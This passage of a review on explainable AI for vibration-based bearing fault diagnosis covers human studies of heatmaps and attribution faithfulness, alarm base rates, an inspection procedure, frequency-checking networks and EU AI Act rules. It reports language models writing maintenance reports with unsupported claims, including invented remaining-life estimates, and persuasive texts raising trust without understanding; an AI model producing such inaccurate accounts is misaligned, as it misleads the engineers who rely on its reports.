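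### Decisions with and without a heatmap

The best evidence that explanations can improve professionals' decisions comes from image inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the 48 available workers from one shift at a Siemens electronics factory. Each had 35 minutes to judge 200 product images as faultless or defective. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from an AI. Randomly chosen workers also saw a heatmap of where the suspected defect lay, so any difference between the groups comes from the heatmap.

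In a second experiment, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either an AI score alone or a score and a heatmap. The table gives the two reliance rates and the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on defective and on faultless cases.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
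| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers improved on both reliance rates and were no slower, taking about five seconds per image. Much of the gain came from overruling correct scores less often. The AI alone reached 95.6%, and workers who saw only the score would have done better by always following it. With heatmaps, the average worker did slightly better than the AI, and 73.1% of the workers beat it.

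The radiologists also became more accurate, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. Part of that drop may be chance, though it is also what we would expect if the heatmaps made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

The difference may arise because some marked spots are easier to check than others. A factory worker can compare the spot with the reference picture and see that a component is missing, but a faint shadow on an X-ray is more ambiguous. If so, an envelope map would help an engineer catch mistakes better than a time-point map, because the engineer can compare a marked frequency with BPFO, whereas a marked impact looks much the same whatever caused it. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is a conjecture to test on vibration analysts.

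Whether more persuasion helps depends on how often the model is right. For a choice between two answers,

share of correct decisions = a · F + (1 − a) · O

where a is the share of cases in which the model is right, F the share of its right predictions that people follow, and O the share of its wrong predictions that they overrule. Among the radiologists, the heatmaps raised F by 9.7 percentage points and lowered O by 6.9. If those changes stayed the same, the heatmaps would add 6.7 points to the share of correct decisions for a model that is right 82% of the time. For a model that is right 55% of the time, they would add only 2.2, and below about 42% they would do harm. This simple calculation counts a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad.

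A network can be nearly perfect on the bearings it was trained on and little better than guessing on others. A study that used only alarms from the training bearings would therefore overstate how much a persuasive map helps. It would also include few mistakes for engineers to catch. If the network is right 95% of the time, about five of every 100 alarms will be wrong, which is too few to measure how well one engineer spots them.

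### A map whose accuracy is known

Baer and colleagues tested with 200 people whether a more faithful attribution map gives the reader a better understanding of the model, as developers of attribution methods usually assume. They used artificial signals so that they could set the accuracy of each map exactly.

1. They made series of 200 points from a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, and added a hump or a dip 30 points wide at a random position. The simulated AI put humps in class A and dips in class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added feature was hard to find by eye.
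2. They drew a heatmap over each series. In one group it covered the true feature exactly. In the other three groups they shifted it sideways, so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it still overlapped the feature. All the maps had the same noise and smoothing and looked equally convincing.
3. Each participant saw maps of only one accuracy level. In 20 training trials they guessed the AI's answer and then learned what it was. In 20 test trials they guessed without being told.

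Even a perfect map showed only where the feature was, so the participant still had to notice whether the curve there formed a hump or a dip. With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

| Overlap of map and feature | Shift, in points | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 4.5 | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
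| 70% | 9 | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 13.5 | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

At 70% and 55% faithfulness, accuracy was clearly lower than with perfect maps. The result at 85% is inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Real attribution methods could plausibly differ in faithfulness by as much as the gap between 85% and 100%, and the experiment does not settle whether a gap of that size matters to a reader.

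Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference in people's scores between 70% and 55%, and they interpret the pattern as a threshold. Much of this plateau may come from the limits of the scale. At 70%, people scored only 4.4 points above guessing, which left almost no room for the further 10-point drop that the researchers had set out to rule out. It is safer to conclude that the maps had nearly stopped being useful by 70%, although 21 of the 30 marked points still lay on the feature.

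Perfect maps did not help everyone either. In that group, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right (80%), which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Most of the others scored much lower, many near 50%. The average of 69% therefore combines people who had learned to use the maps with people who had not. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%.

Some participants also predicted the AI well but did not correctly explain its rule. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 correctly named the local peaks and troughs, nine described some other pattern, and two gave none. Some of these 11 may have learned the right association without being able to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people mentioned only the coloured regions and no property of the curve underneath. They may have found the map's format too difficult for its accuracy to matter.

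The participants' ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. In the group with perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed, although almost nobody in those groups could predict it. The ratings of understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness and helpfulness correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but at most 0.24 with test accuracy. The group with perfect maps was the only one in which every rating correlated with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). This is a problem for evaluating explanations by questionnaire, because ratings would be most useful when the quality of the map is unknown.

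### What carries over to vibration

Baer and colleagues recruited their participants online. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and about a third had a technical background. The median session took just over 12 minutes. Vibration analysts have years of practice, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how they would do.

The task was also simpler than diagnosing a bearing from a time-point map. Participants only had to look at the shape of one region, which held all the evidence, whereas an analyst would have to measure the spacing of about 18 marked impacts in a vibration window and compare it with a calculated value. If more than half of the participants failed to make good use of perfect maps of a single hump, engineers without training in attribution methods may also need help with maps of repeated impacts.

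Unlike the participants, however, an engineer can check a map against the bearing's characteristic frequencies. If an inaccurate map shifted the peak in a CWRU window by one step of the spectrum, from 108 to 114 Hz, the peak would fall outside even a 5% tolerance around BPFO, and an engineer who checked would notice the error. If the map shifted the peak by nine steps, to the inner-ring frequency of 162 Hz, the same engineer could confidently name the wrong part. Knowing the characteristic frequencies helps engineers catch errors that make no mechanical sense, but it may also make them more likely to believe a plausible error.

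The experiment also left out the difficulty that a network can rely on the wrong feature. The simulated AI was always right and always used the true feature, so a map that correctly showed what the AI used also showed what mattered for the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when the map reveals it. For bearings, such a study could include a network that recognises faults by a hum from the test rig, with a misleading map that marks BPFO instead. Engineers would probably rate that map above an accurate one that marks the hum.

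### Putting the map into words

Some readers look only at the colours, so an obvious remedy is to add a sentence that describes what the map means. *Bridging the Gap*, Amin's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, did this for pump engineers without training in machine learning. The thesis builds on a case study of a pump's predicted wear that *Condition monitoring machine learning explanations by design*, by Amin, Brown and colleagues, had presented to condition-monitoring specialists.

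The thesis uses measurements of flow and head, the pressure the pump adds, instead of vibration. The thrust bearing carries the load along the shaft and shifts as it wears. A linear regression predicts its position from the current flow and head and the previous flow, head and bearing position. SHAP then scores each input. Amin's program turns the scores into short texts about the most influential inputs and into coloured markers on a pump curve, the chart of head against flow that pump engineers already use. A marker is red if the sum of the SHAP scores is positive, which suggests more bearing movement, green if it is negative, and cyan if it is zero.

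Putting the result on a familiar chart is sensible for the same reason that bearing analysts prefer an envelope spectrum to a time-point map. But few or no pump experts were available to judge the explanations, so Amin compared the colours with a rule based on the pump affinity laws. Under these laws, a pump's flow rises in proportion to its speed, head with the square of speed and power with the cube of speed. The rule coloured a measurement red if the change in power was above average and green if it was below. The two sets of colours agreed for 71.2% of the measurements.

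This agreement is weak evidence for the explanations. SHAP scores add up to a fixed total, so the colour depends only on whether the model predicts more or less movement than average. Any other way of dividing that total among the inputs would produce the same colours and the same 71.2%. The comparison tests the model's predictions against a rule about power, not whether SHAP gave the right inputs high scores or whether an engineer would understand the chart.

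The thesis also shows how a description can go wrong. Amin reports that, over the whole data set, a higher previous bearing position raises the predicted position. But when discussing single predictions, Amin takes a blue bar for the same input as evidence that increasing the previous position lowers the predicted position. A linear regression has one fixed slope for each input, so the two statements cannot both be true of the same model. The blue bar means that this measurement lowered the prediction relative to the average, most likely because the previous position was itself low. An engineer who believed the second statement would expect a bearing that had moved further to move back. A short trial with a few pump engineers might have exposed the mistake.

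Language models can now write such descriptions for almost any plot. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how people react to them. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol pictures of seven explanation plots, with information about each model and its task, and had it write a structured explanation of each plot. The plots included SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a circuit board, but none used vibration data. The 128 online participants rated all seven plots with and without the text on scales from 1 to 5, with the order reversed for half of the comparison.

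| Mean rating | Plot alone | Plot with text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Rated understanding rose for all seven plots, and people who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Only 75 participants passed all three attention checks, but their results were almost the same as the full group's. Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in rated understanding. Truss and colleagues suggest that the text may help people understand the plot, or that its logical tone may create an illusion of understanding, but they cannot tell which from the ratings.

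Some details of the experiment make the illusion a serious possibility. The explanation of the circuit board was about 200 words long, which takes most of a minute to read, but the texts lengthened the time people spent on a page by only about 5%, a difference that could be chance. Reading a text that long would add only 5% if people already spent about a quarter of an hour on each plot. If they spent less, they must have skimmed the text or looked at the plot less. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 63 other participants, texts by the older model GPT-4o raised the ratings at least as much (by 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust), so the ratings may not depend much on how good the text is.

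The texts also contained reasons to trust the system that were unrelated to the prediction being explained. Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to include any known improvements in accuracy. Participants who saw the circuit board therefore read that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, the result of Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment. Rated understanding rose most for this plot, by 0.53 points. A similar sentence beside a bearing alarm could raise an engineer's trust in a network that had never been tested on that machine.

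Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance before anyone uses such texts where mistakes have serious consequences. For a vibration alarm, an error-detection task could use a text that wrongly assigns a peak at 162 Hz to the outer ring of the CWRU bearing, or one that repeats the thesis's misreading of a blue bar. Ratings of understanding and trust might rise just as much for these incorrect texts as for correct ones.

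## Deciding what to do with an alarm and its explanation

An engineer who receives an alarm can stop the machine, inspect it, measure again or let it run. An explanation helps with that choice if it separates real alarms from false ones. How well it must separate them depends on how rare faults are.

### How many alarms are real

In an invented example, a plant has 1,000 machines, and 10 of them have a damaged bearing. The network raises an alarm for 95% of the damaged machines and 2% of the healthy ones. On average, that gives 9.5 real alarms and 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 false ones, so 32% of the alarms are real. On a test set with equal numbers of damaged and healthy machines, 98% of the same network's alarms would be real. The difference arises only because damage is rarer in the plant.

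Suppose the engineer now looks at the explanation for each alarm and sets aside the alarms whose explanation looks wrong.

| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Kept by a check that passes 80% of real and 20% of false alarms | 7.6 | 4.0 | 66% |
| Set aside by the same check | 1.9 | 15.8 | 11% |
| Kept when the map looks convincing for 90% of both | 8.6 | 17.8 | 32% |

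The share depends on a ratio:

odds after the check = odds before × (pass rate of real alarms / pass rate of false alarms)

An explanation helps a decision only if it looks different when the model is wrong. Before the check, the odds that the alarm is real are 9.5 to 19.8, or 0.48. The useful check multiplies them by four, to about 1.9. The convincing map leaves them at 0.48, however much the engineer likes it, because it looks the same whether the model is right or wrong.

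Even a useful check sets aside 1.9 of the real faults. A machine in the set-aside group has an 11% chance of being damaged, compared with 1% for a machine picked at random, so the engineer should measure it again rather than close the alarm.

The example assumes one verdict per machine, but a monitoring system can produce many more. At 12 kHz, windows of 2,000 samples arrive six times a second. If 2% of healthy windows raised an alarm at random, each healthy machine would cause a false alarm about every eight seconds. Requiring an alarm to persist over many windows removes these random errors. It doesn't help if the network mistakes the way a bearing is mounted for a fault, because that error recurs in every window.

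### From the alarm to the inspection

Take an outer-ring alarm on the CWRU motor. The engineer can work through these steps in order, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Check the sensor and the speed.** Look at the raw signal for dropouts, clipped peaks or a shifted average. Then compute BPFO from the shaft speed at the time of the recording.
2. **Read the envelope spectrum.** Use a recording of at least a second, and read it before looking at the network's map, which might influence the reading. One second resolves 1 Hz, enough to separate the multiples of BPFO and BPFI that a single window merges.
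3. **Compare the attribution with the computed frequency.** Compute the map over the envelope spectrum and see whether the high scores fall at 107.55 Hz and its multiples. Check a map over plain frequencies as well.
4. **Change the signal and run the network again.** Remove the fault's rhythm from the window and see whether the alarm goes away.
5. **Take a second measurement.** Use another sensor position, another speed or another day.
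6. **Record what the inspection finds.** Include the cases in which it finds nothing.

Steps 2 and 5 test the bearing, and steps 3 and 4 test the network. A clear BPFO peak in a long recording justifies an inspection regardless of which parts of the signal the network used.

| Envelope spectrum | What the network relies on | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear peaks at BPFO | BPFO | plan the inspection |
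| Clear peaks at BPFO | something else | plan the inspection, and treat the network's other alarms with more suspicion |
| No peaks | frequencies that move with shaft speed | measure again soon, since the damage may be very early or very late |
| No peaks | a fixed hum or a sensor fault | repair the sensor or find the hum, then measure again |

For step 3, the engineer also needs a list of harmless frequencies. In *Interpretable Sensor Importance-Based Multi-Sensor Integration for Condition Monitoring of Rotating Machinery*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, the network's attention weights for a healthy test pump showed strong peaks at multiples of four times the shaft speed, because the pump's impeller has four blades. At a shaft speed of 30 Hz, four times the shaft speed is 120 Hz, only two spectral steps from the CWRU motor's BPFO in a window of 2,000 samples. The engineer also needs to check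 the formulas, because the paper's formula for the cage frequency has a plus sign where a fixed outer ring requires a minus, which would give 18 Hz instead of 12 Hz for the CWRU bearing.

Step 4 is a simple version of a counterfactual explanation. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys methods that search for the smallest change to a time series that makes the classifier assign it a different class. Many minimise a sum of two terms, one for how far the output is from the desired class and one for the distance from the original series. Further terms can limit how many points change or rule out physically impossible series. Without such limits, the smallest change to a vibration window could be scattered noise that no repair would produce.

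A change to one known property is easier to interpret. The engineer can take the envelope of the window, remove the variation at BPFO and all its multiples, rebuild the signal with the original ringing angle and run the network on it. The multiples have to be removed too, because removing only the variation at BPFO would push the envelope below zero just before each impact.

The test also needs a control that removes the same number of other frequencies. For this bearing, frequencies a third of the way from one multiple of BPFO to the next, starting at about 143 Hz, are safer than those halfway, because the first halfway point is 161 Hz, almost exactly BPFI. If the outer-ring probability drops sharply when BPFO and its multiples are removed but stays high in the control, the network depends on the fault's repetition rate in this window.

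For step 5, the pump study suggests where a second sensor can help. Kim and colleagues drilled 3 mm holes in the bearing rings and mounted one accelerometer near the drive-end bearing and another at the opposite end. They trained their network at 20 and 30 Hz and tested it at four speeds in between, where it reached 99.5% accuracy. It weighted the drive-end sensor 0.64 and the other 0.36, consistent with the fault's position. A stronger test would put the same fault at the other end and see whether the weights swap. An engineer can also compare the height of the BPFO peak at the two housings without a network.

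Records from step 6 help with later alarms. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, reports that power plant operators found comparisons with similar past cases very helpful, especially with links to logbook entries. It also lists the shortage of labelled fault data as an obstacle to training. Inspection records that name the individual bearing can serve as past cases and as labelled data, and they let engineers later test the network on bearings that were not in its training data.

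The engineer can also use the records to judge whether the check works, but only by inspecting some of the set-aside alarms. Otherwise the engineer won't learn how many real faults the check rejects. A reliable estimate of how often real faults pass the check takes a long time to collect. If 8 of the first 10 confirmed faults passed, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

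### Models that return a frequency to check

Engineers have no reference value to compare an attribution map with, but researchers can train a network to output a quantity that has one. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, from July 2026, describes DENet, a network that outputs for each window a fault class, an estimated characteristic frequency in hertz, and the times at which impulses occur. The engineer computes BPFO or BPFI for the predicted class and compares it with the estimated frequency.

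During training, the target frequency for a faulty window is the theoretical frequency of its fault, and for a healthy window it is the shaft speed. If all the data came from a single shaft speed, the network could learn one fixed number per class. To discourage this, the researchers stretched or squeezed about half of the training windows in time, by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25, and scaled the target frequency to match. Adding the extra outputs changed accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points across four network designs.

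A large gap between the estimated and the theoretical frequency was a good warning sign. The table covers every window of the Paderborn test set in which the network diagnosed a fault.

| Gap between estimate and theory | Fault diagnoses | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5 to 10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
| 10 to 20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

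An engineer who accepted only diagnoses with a gap of 10 Hz or less would keep 90% of the correct diagnoses and 6% of the wrong ones. In the example plant, a check with those pass rates would raise the share of alarms that are real from 32% to 88%.

Results in a real plant are likely to be worse, because the bearings had artificial damage and ran at one speed. Overlapping windows also seem to have been divided at random between the training and test sets, which causes the data leakage described earlier.

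The network's ordinary confidence score was at least as good a warning as the frequency gap. A wrong diagnosis had lower confidence than a correct one 98.3% of the time, and a larger frequency gap 97.0% of the time. On a second data set, JNU, recorded at three speeds, the figures were 96.9% and 87.1%. The gap was most useful among diagnoses with a confidence above 0.99. On the Paderborn data, 7 of 905 of these were wrong when the gap exceeded 10 Hz, compared with 7 of 15,960 when it was smaller. This is an 18-fold difference in error rate, but it is based on only 14 errors.

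DENet's Paderborn windows contain only about 1.2 outer-ring periods, too few to measure a repetition rate, so its estimate probably doesn't measure the fault's rhythm. The researchers presume the network uses other properties of the signal, such as how quickly the ringing decays.

The time-stretching does not rule this out, because it changes the pitch of the ringing and the repetition rate by the same factor. A network could infer the factor from the pitch alone. On a real machine, a change of speed alters the repetition rate but not the pitch. The JNU results suggest that the network uses some information about speed, since its average error was 6.10 Hz, compared with 9.37 Hz for the best fixed guess per class.

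The impulse locations can't settle the matter. In the paper's example, the network estimated 74.63 Hz for an outer-ring fault with a theoretical frequency of 76.32 Hz, but it marked only one impulse, so an engineer could not measure the spacing between impulses. The network also marks impulses in healthy bearings, because its training labels came from any strong burst in the envelope.

The frequency gap cannot reveal missed faults either. The network classified 182 damaged windows as healthy, 178 of them with inner-ring faults. For most misclassified inner-ring windows, the frequency estimate also moved to the shaft speed, the value for a healthy bearing. Both outputs come from the same internal representation, so they tend to fail together. An envelope spectrum from a longer recording doesn't have this weakness because it is computed without the network.

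### Advice written by a language model

In the DENet study, a language model also writes a maintenance report from the network's outputs. When a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given detailed instructions, 10% to 12% of its reports contained claims that the outputs did not support, including invented estimates of remaining life. After the model was fine-tuned on example reports, the share fell to 2% of 200 reports.

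Fine-tuning also taught the model to recommend repair, rather than further checks, when the confidence exceeded 0.99 and the frequency matched closely. The researchers had counted requests for further checks in such cases as errors. This advice is reasonable on the test data, where such diagnoses were almost never wrong. On a new machine, the confidence score may be much less reliable, and the report would not suggest the second measurement when the engineer needs it.

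*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) leaves less to the language model. The paper comes from largely the same group as DENet and concerns the cutters of computer-controlled milling machines. A network classifies a cutter's wear as incipient, normal or severe, mainly from vibration. A program then scores each input measurement by occlusion, replacing it with its average. The program adds the recent trend of each important measurement, a second classifier's result, and a flag if the two classifiers disagree or the confidence is below 0.85. A fixed rule uses these results to choose an instruction: continue, replace the tool or review it now. The language model writes the report but cannot change the instruction.

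The language model was unreliable without this evidence. When it was given only the verdict and confidence, 228 of its 349 readable reports contained unsupported claims about measurements or trends. With the full record and a carefully designed prompt, 550 of 552 reports matched the record completely, and the other two were unreadable.

Three engineers with over ten years' experience then rated 100 cases without knowing which reports came from the language model. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence in making a decision averaged 2.98 for a simple fill-in template, 3.58 for a better template and 3.92 for the language model. The better template grouped the evidence for and against the verdict and summarised the trends. Across four ratings, it achieved 59% to 77% of the language model's improvement over the simple template. A plant should probably try a good template first, because it takes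 less than a hundredth of a second, compared with ten seconds for the language model, and its reports can't contain invented information.

These ratings did not test the engineers' decisions. A report can also match its evidence perfectly and still contain a wrong classification from the network. The network's macro-F1 was 98% when its training data included other passes by the same cutters but 56% on a cutter that was not in its training data, and the reports would read just as fluently in both cases.

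Attributions can fail to reveal a wrong diagnosis. On a second data set, from NASA, the system classified a cutter with normal wear as severely worn, and all the top-ranked measurements supported that classification. An operator who read only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt the result. The system flagged the case for review because its confidence was only 0.68.

On the whole NASA set, the flag marked 24 of 25 wrong verdicts and 21 of 121 correct ones. In the alarm example's terms, it passed 83% of the correct verdicts and 4% of the wrong ones. A written report should therefore show such a flag before its list of reasons.

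The reasons can also sound more mechanical than they are. The three highest-ranked measurements were the average accelerometer readings along the three axes. Chen and colleagues note that these mostly reflect the sensor's offset and slow drift, and may track cutting time. A sentence about "average vibration" could lead an operator to look for a mechanical cause that doesn't exist, even though the language model's prompt rules out suggesting physical causes.

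### What else trust in a plant rests on

Tan and Hoffmann (2026), from the research department of the equipment maker ABB, write in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* that plant operators and technicians will switch software off the first time it gives a false output they can't explain. This is a practitioners' judgement, not a measurement, but it makes early false alarms more of a concern. If 32% of alarms are real, the chance that the first three are all real is about 3%. The useful check raises that chance to 28%.

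Customers in this industry are used to systems that run predictably for five to ten years or more, so a field record matters more than a benchmark score. Small test sets add little to that record. The Paderborn data include six healthy bearings. Even if a network raised no false alarms on them, its actual false-alarm rate per bearing could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 healthy machines without a false alarm.

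Whether to inspect the set-aside alarms depends on the cost of a missed fault, so the same network and map can justify different decisions for different machines. In the example plant, finding the 1.9 faults among these alarms takes 17.7 inspections, or about nine per fault. Inspecting them all is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than about nine inspections. That may well be true for a compressor whose failure stops a production line, but not for a fan with a spare beside it.

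In the EXPLAIN Project's evaluation, power plant operators stressed that the AI should only raise alerts and leave the final judgement to them. The guidebook adds that operators often don't distinguish a model from its explanation, so a bad attribution map can damage their trust in a good network. A plant therefore needs to name who may close an alarm and show that person the flag, the computed frequencies and the record of past cases.

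Vibration analysts can be certified under standards such as ISO 18436-2, which defines four categories of skill. A certificate is evidence that an analyst can read a spectrum, but not that they can read an attribution map. An explanation that gives the shaft speed, BPFO and the height of the peaks lets analysts use their skill with spectra and defend the decision to colleagues.

### When the EU AI Act would apply

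The EU AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, but as of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. Whether they will apply to a fault classifier depends on its purpose and where it is installed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency are excluded, and these would presumably include a classifier sold only to reduce downtime. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, list detecting worn parts as a safety function if their failure may harm people or property.

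A safety purpose alone does not make a classifier high-risk. There are three main cases.

- **Critical infrastructure.** The duties apply from 2 December 2027, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports. They would reach a classifier that serves as a safety component in, for example, the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
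- **Products such as lifts, pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres.** The classifier must be a safety component of the product or a regulated product itself, and EU law must require a third party to assess the product. The duties apply from 2 August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes effect on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.
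- **Machinery.** This covers most pumps, fans and machine tools. The July amendment moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so the Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP explains. Manufacturers follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead.

Where the duties apply, Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight. Neither article requires attribution maps.
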